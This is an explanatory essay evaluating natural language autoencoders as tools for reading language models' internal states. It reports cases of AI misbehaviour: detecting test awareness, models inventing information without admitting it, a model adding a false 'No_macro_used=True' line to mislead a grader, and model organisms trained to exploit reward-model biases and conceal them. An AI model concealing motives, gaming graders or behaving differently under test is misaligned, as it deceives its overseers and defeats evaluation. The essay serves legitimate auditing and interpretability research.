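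The blackmail test shows the measure can be too low. Suspicion of a test appeared more often in Opus's responses than in the NLA's descriptions. One reason is that the responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the remark about a test was only a small part of them. If the remark makes up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time.

Even descriptions of the tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test, so sampling isn't the whole explanation. The omission is worrying because a model's open statement that it suspects a test is the closest thing this study has to ground truth. A low score on another evaluation is therefore poor evidence that Opus suspected nothing.

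### Suspicion or recognition?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but deny that the study shows this state is a belief. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way.

Some of the study's own examples support them. One description that counted as aware said that the text was "consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a test's format without thinking that it is being tested. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had apparently picked up the topic rather than any suspicion of being tested.

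The researchers controlled for one confusion of this kind by including real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Such conversations can look a lot like safety tests, but measured awareness was low in the real-use controls. A similar control for the exam questions would be real conversations in which students paste in their homework.

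Steering avoids changes to the prompt's format, but if the NLA reads activations that still contain the added direction, it may only describe what the researchers put there.

The verbalizer may also have learned the phrase "this is a test" from Claude's warm-start summaries. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, training removed useless remarks about Carthage. But training could keep this phrase, because it would help the reconstructor if test prompts produce similar activations, whether or not the model suspects it is being tested.

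Evidence that the state affects behaviour would strengthen the case for calling it a belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved more often when steering removed its test-recognition direction. But that direction didn't come from an NLA, so the result is better evidence that Sonnet has such a state than that the NLA describes Opus accurately.

One could also ask Opus whether a transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because Opus might notice clues that it had missed while responding, or might lie. They speculate that the NLA is less prone to both problems because it receives only one activation at a time and is trained to describe that activation fully. They add that a linear probe might do as well.

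Bazzani and Mossing devised a test in which part of the hidden truth is observable. They gave 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, to Qwen3-8B, which couldn't complete them because some required information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented the information and didn't admit it. A judge then looked in the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen was making something up, such as "mock license records". The judge raised a false alarm on about 1% of transcripts without an invention. We know that Qwen invented the information, but not that it knew it was being untruthful. Scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare types of NLA.

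### When another method agrees

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several of the NLA's claims with other methods. In one case, Opus seemed to favor its own answer of 491 over the rigged tool's 492. They checked this with an *attribution graph*, a map of how strongly features affect one another and the output. A feature for "ends in 91", active while Opus processed the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

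The two methods agree about the arithmetic. But the NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, and the graph doesn't show whether Opus meant to mislead anyone. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. That interpretation is reasonable, but the NLA is the only evidence for it.

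In another case, early versions of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One answered in Russian after a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five transcripts, in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language Opus would use appeared in the descriptions well before the switch, and other foreign languages rarely appeared.

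The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to respond to subtle signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found data that matched this description.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method is wrong about 20% of claims. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only 4% of claims. If their errors have the same cause, both could be wrong about the same 20%, and the second method would then add nothing.

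The training data is the best check here because faulty examples are in the dataset whether or not the readout is accurate. But the data supports only part of the NLA's account, since such examples could teach Opus to believe that the user was Russian, or just to prepare a Russian answer whenever certain cues appeared.

The attribution graph is less independent, since it is made from activations of the same model. Such graphs often also depend on a replacement network, which imitates the original but has parts that people can inspect. Šekrst and Geld point out that the explanation is then about the replacement, and applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful. Intervening on the original model reduces this problem. For example, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and swapped the feature for Texas with one for California. The original model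 answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A replacement that misrepresented the computation would probably have predicted effects that didn't appear.

Agreement can also be too general to support a specific claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history can't confirm that the model is representing a particular king.

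Šekrst and Geld object more broadly that independent checks are available mainly where people need them least. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was once told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described this as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can see that the line is false, but the NLA's claim about the motive is much harder to check.

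They compare this with a psychology experiment from 2005, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

### A model with a planted secret

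A *model organism* supplies such a record, because researchers train the secret into it. Marks and colleagues introduced the best-known example in 2025. Its secret concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and sometimes favour the wrong ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, which researchers had trained in two stages:

1. They added invented documents to its training text. These described a fictional study from the University of Oxford that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
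2. They taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

In the original version, the model also acted on the five biases that the second stage had left out. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing what reward models rate highly, not just 47 separate habits.

In 2025, four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its secret. Three succeeded, all with access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the teams with an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the earlier research. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA or an SAE, or search the training data. The NLA and SAE were trained only on generic text, without the Oxford documents.

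The agent won only if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models; noticing a habit, such as the chocolate, wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rule adapted from an earlier one that gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rule until it matched their verdicts, and then kept it fixed for all the runs.

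| Training data the agent could search | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None | The agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools |
| All of it | NLAs raised the success rate, while SAEs didn't help |
| Only the text from the first stage | Searching worked well by itself, and NLAs gave no benefit |

The success rates in the first row come from Anthropic's summary. The agent did clearly better with NLAs, but still failed about six times out of seven. NLAs mainly helped it connect a habit it had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias, and didn't help it find many more of the model's odd habits.

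### Does a useful hint have to be true?

In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a phrase such as "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions. The agent could use this hint to succeed regardless of where the phrase came from.

The mention of the Oxford study may not have come from the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned about the study and might have produced the mention from its own weights. Li and colleagues found something similar when their readers supplied facts about invented people that the target model had never learned. This may not matter much to an auditor, because the knowledge is in the model organism's weights in either case, but it does matter if someone cites the result as evidence that NLAs describe activations correctly.

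One finding suggests that the activation contributed to the hints. When the researchers trained NLAs on a later layer of the same model, these often mentioned the specific biases but didn't mention reward models. If memory alone explained the hints, we might expect NLAs from both layers to produce them. A more direct test would be to take activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipes and give them to the NLA that mentioned reward models. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, the phrase would be coming from the verbalizer.

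### The choice of layer

The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, which the researchers chose because earlier work on the same model organism had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The unsuccessful ones read a layer two-thirds of the way through, like the NLAs in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main evaluations of three Claude models. An auditor who used this standard layer on an unfamiliar model could have missed the secret and would have had no reason to try another layer.

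Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem with models trained to keep a secret word. Their basic NLA was trained on layer 24, but for six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then built an NLA that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 together. It did better on these six words and about as well or better on their other tests.

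So information missing from an NLA's output at one layer may still be present at another layer. This also applies to the evaluation-awareness study, which found almost no awareness on some evaluations but used an NLA at only one layer.

### Do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

A planted secret can test a readout only as far as it resembles the traits auditors worry about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) investigated how much it matters how the secret is planted. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

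An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write varied text openings for the target to continue, and didn't look inside the target.

The study didn't include NLAs, but it did include five tools that use a model's internals, among them SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on the training:

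| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate with tools that use internals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The tools helped most with models that had learned from documents, which is how the reward-model organism first learned about its biases. The NLA's success there may overstate how well it would do on a trait that emerged in another way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and unusually readable part of a model's representations. The Oxford documents also gave the secret a name, which a natural trait might not have.

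Rankings of tools also vary between studies. Anthropic later rebuilt the reward-model organism on Llama 3.3 70B. Simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs failed to find its secret, while an SAE for the ordinary Llama had an active feature related to reinforcement learning. In another 2025 auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

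Success rates also depend on the agent. For a model that cheated on programming problems, SAE features pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models to be more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A tool's success rate therefore doesn't directly measure how often its descriptions are true.

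Researchers can avoid planted secrets by testing explanations of behaviour that arose naturally. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues collected proposed causes of a model's behaviour and edited the prompt to test each one. They counted a claim that an edit would matter as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the frequency by 15 points or less. For example, whether a model misstated a function's range depended on whether the function's parameters were called "max" and "min" or "a" and "b".

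The false claims are a serious challenge, because each was a hypothesis that an investigator thought worth testing. NLAs did no better on the test than a reader with only the transcript, but the test covers only causes that someone can edit in the prompt. A claim that Opus suspected it was being tested would count only if it predicted which edits would change its behavior.
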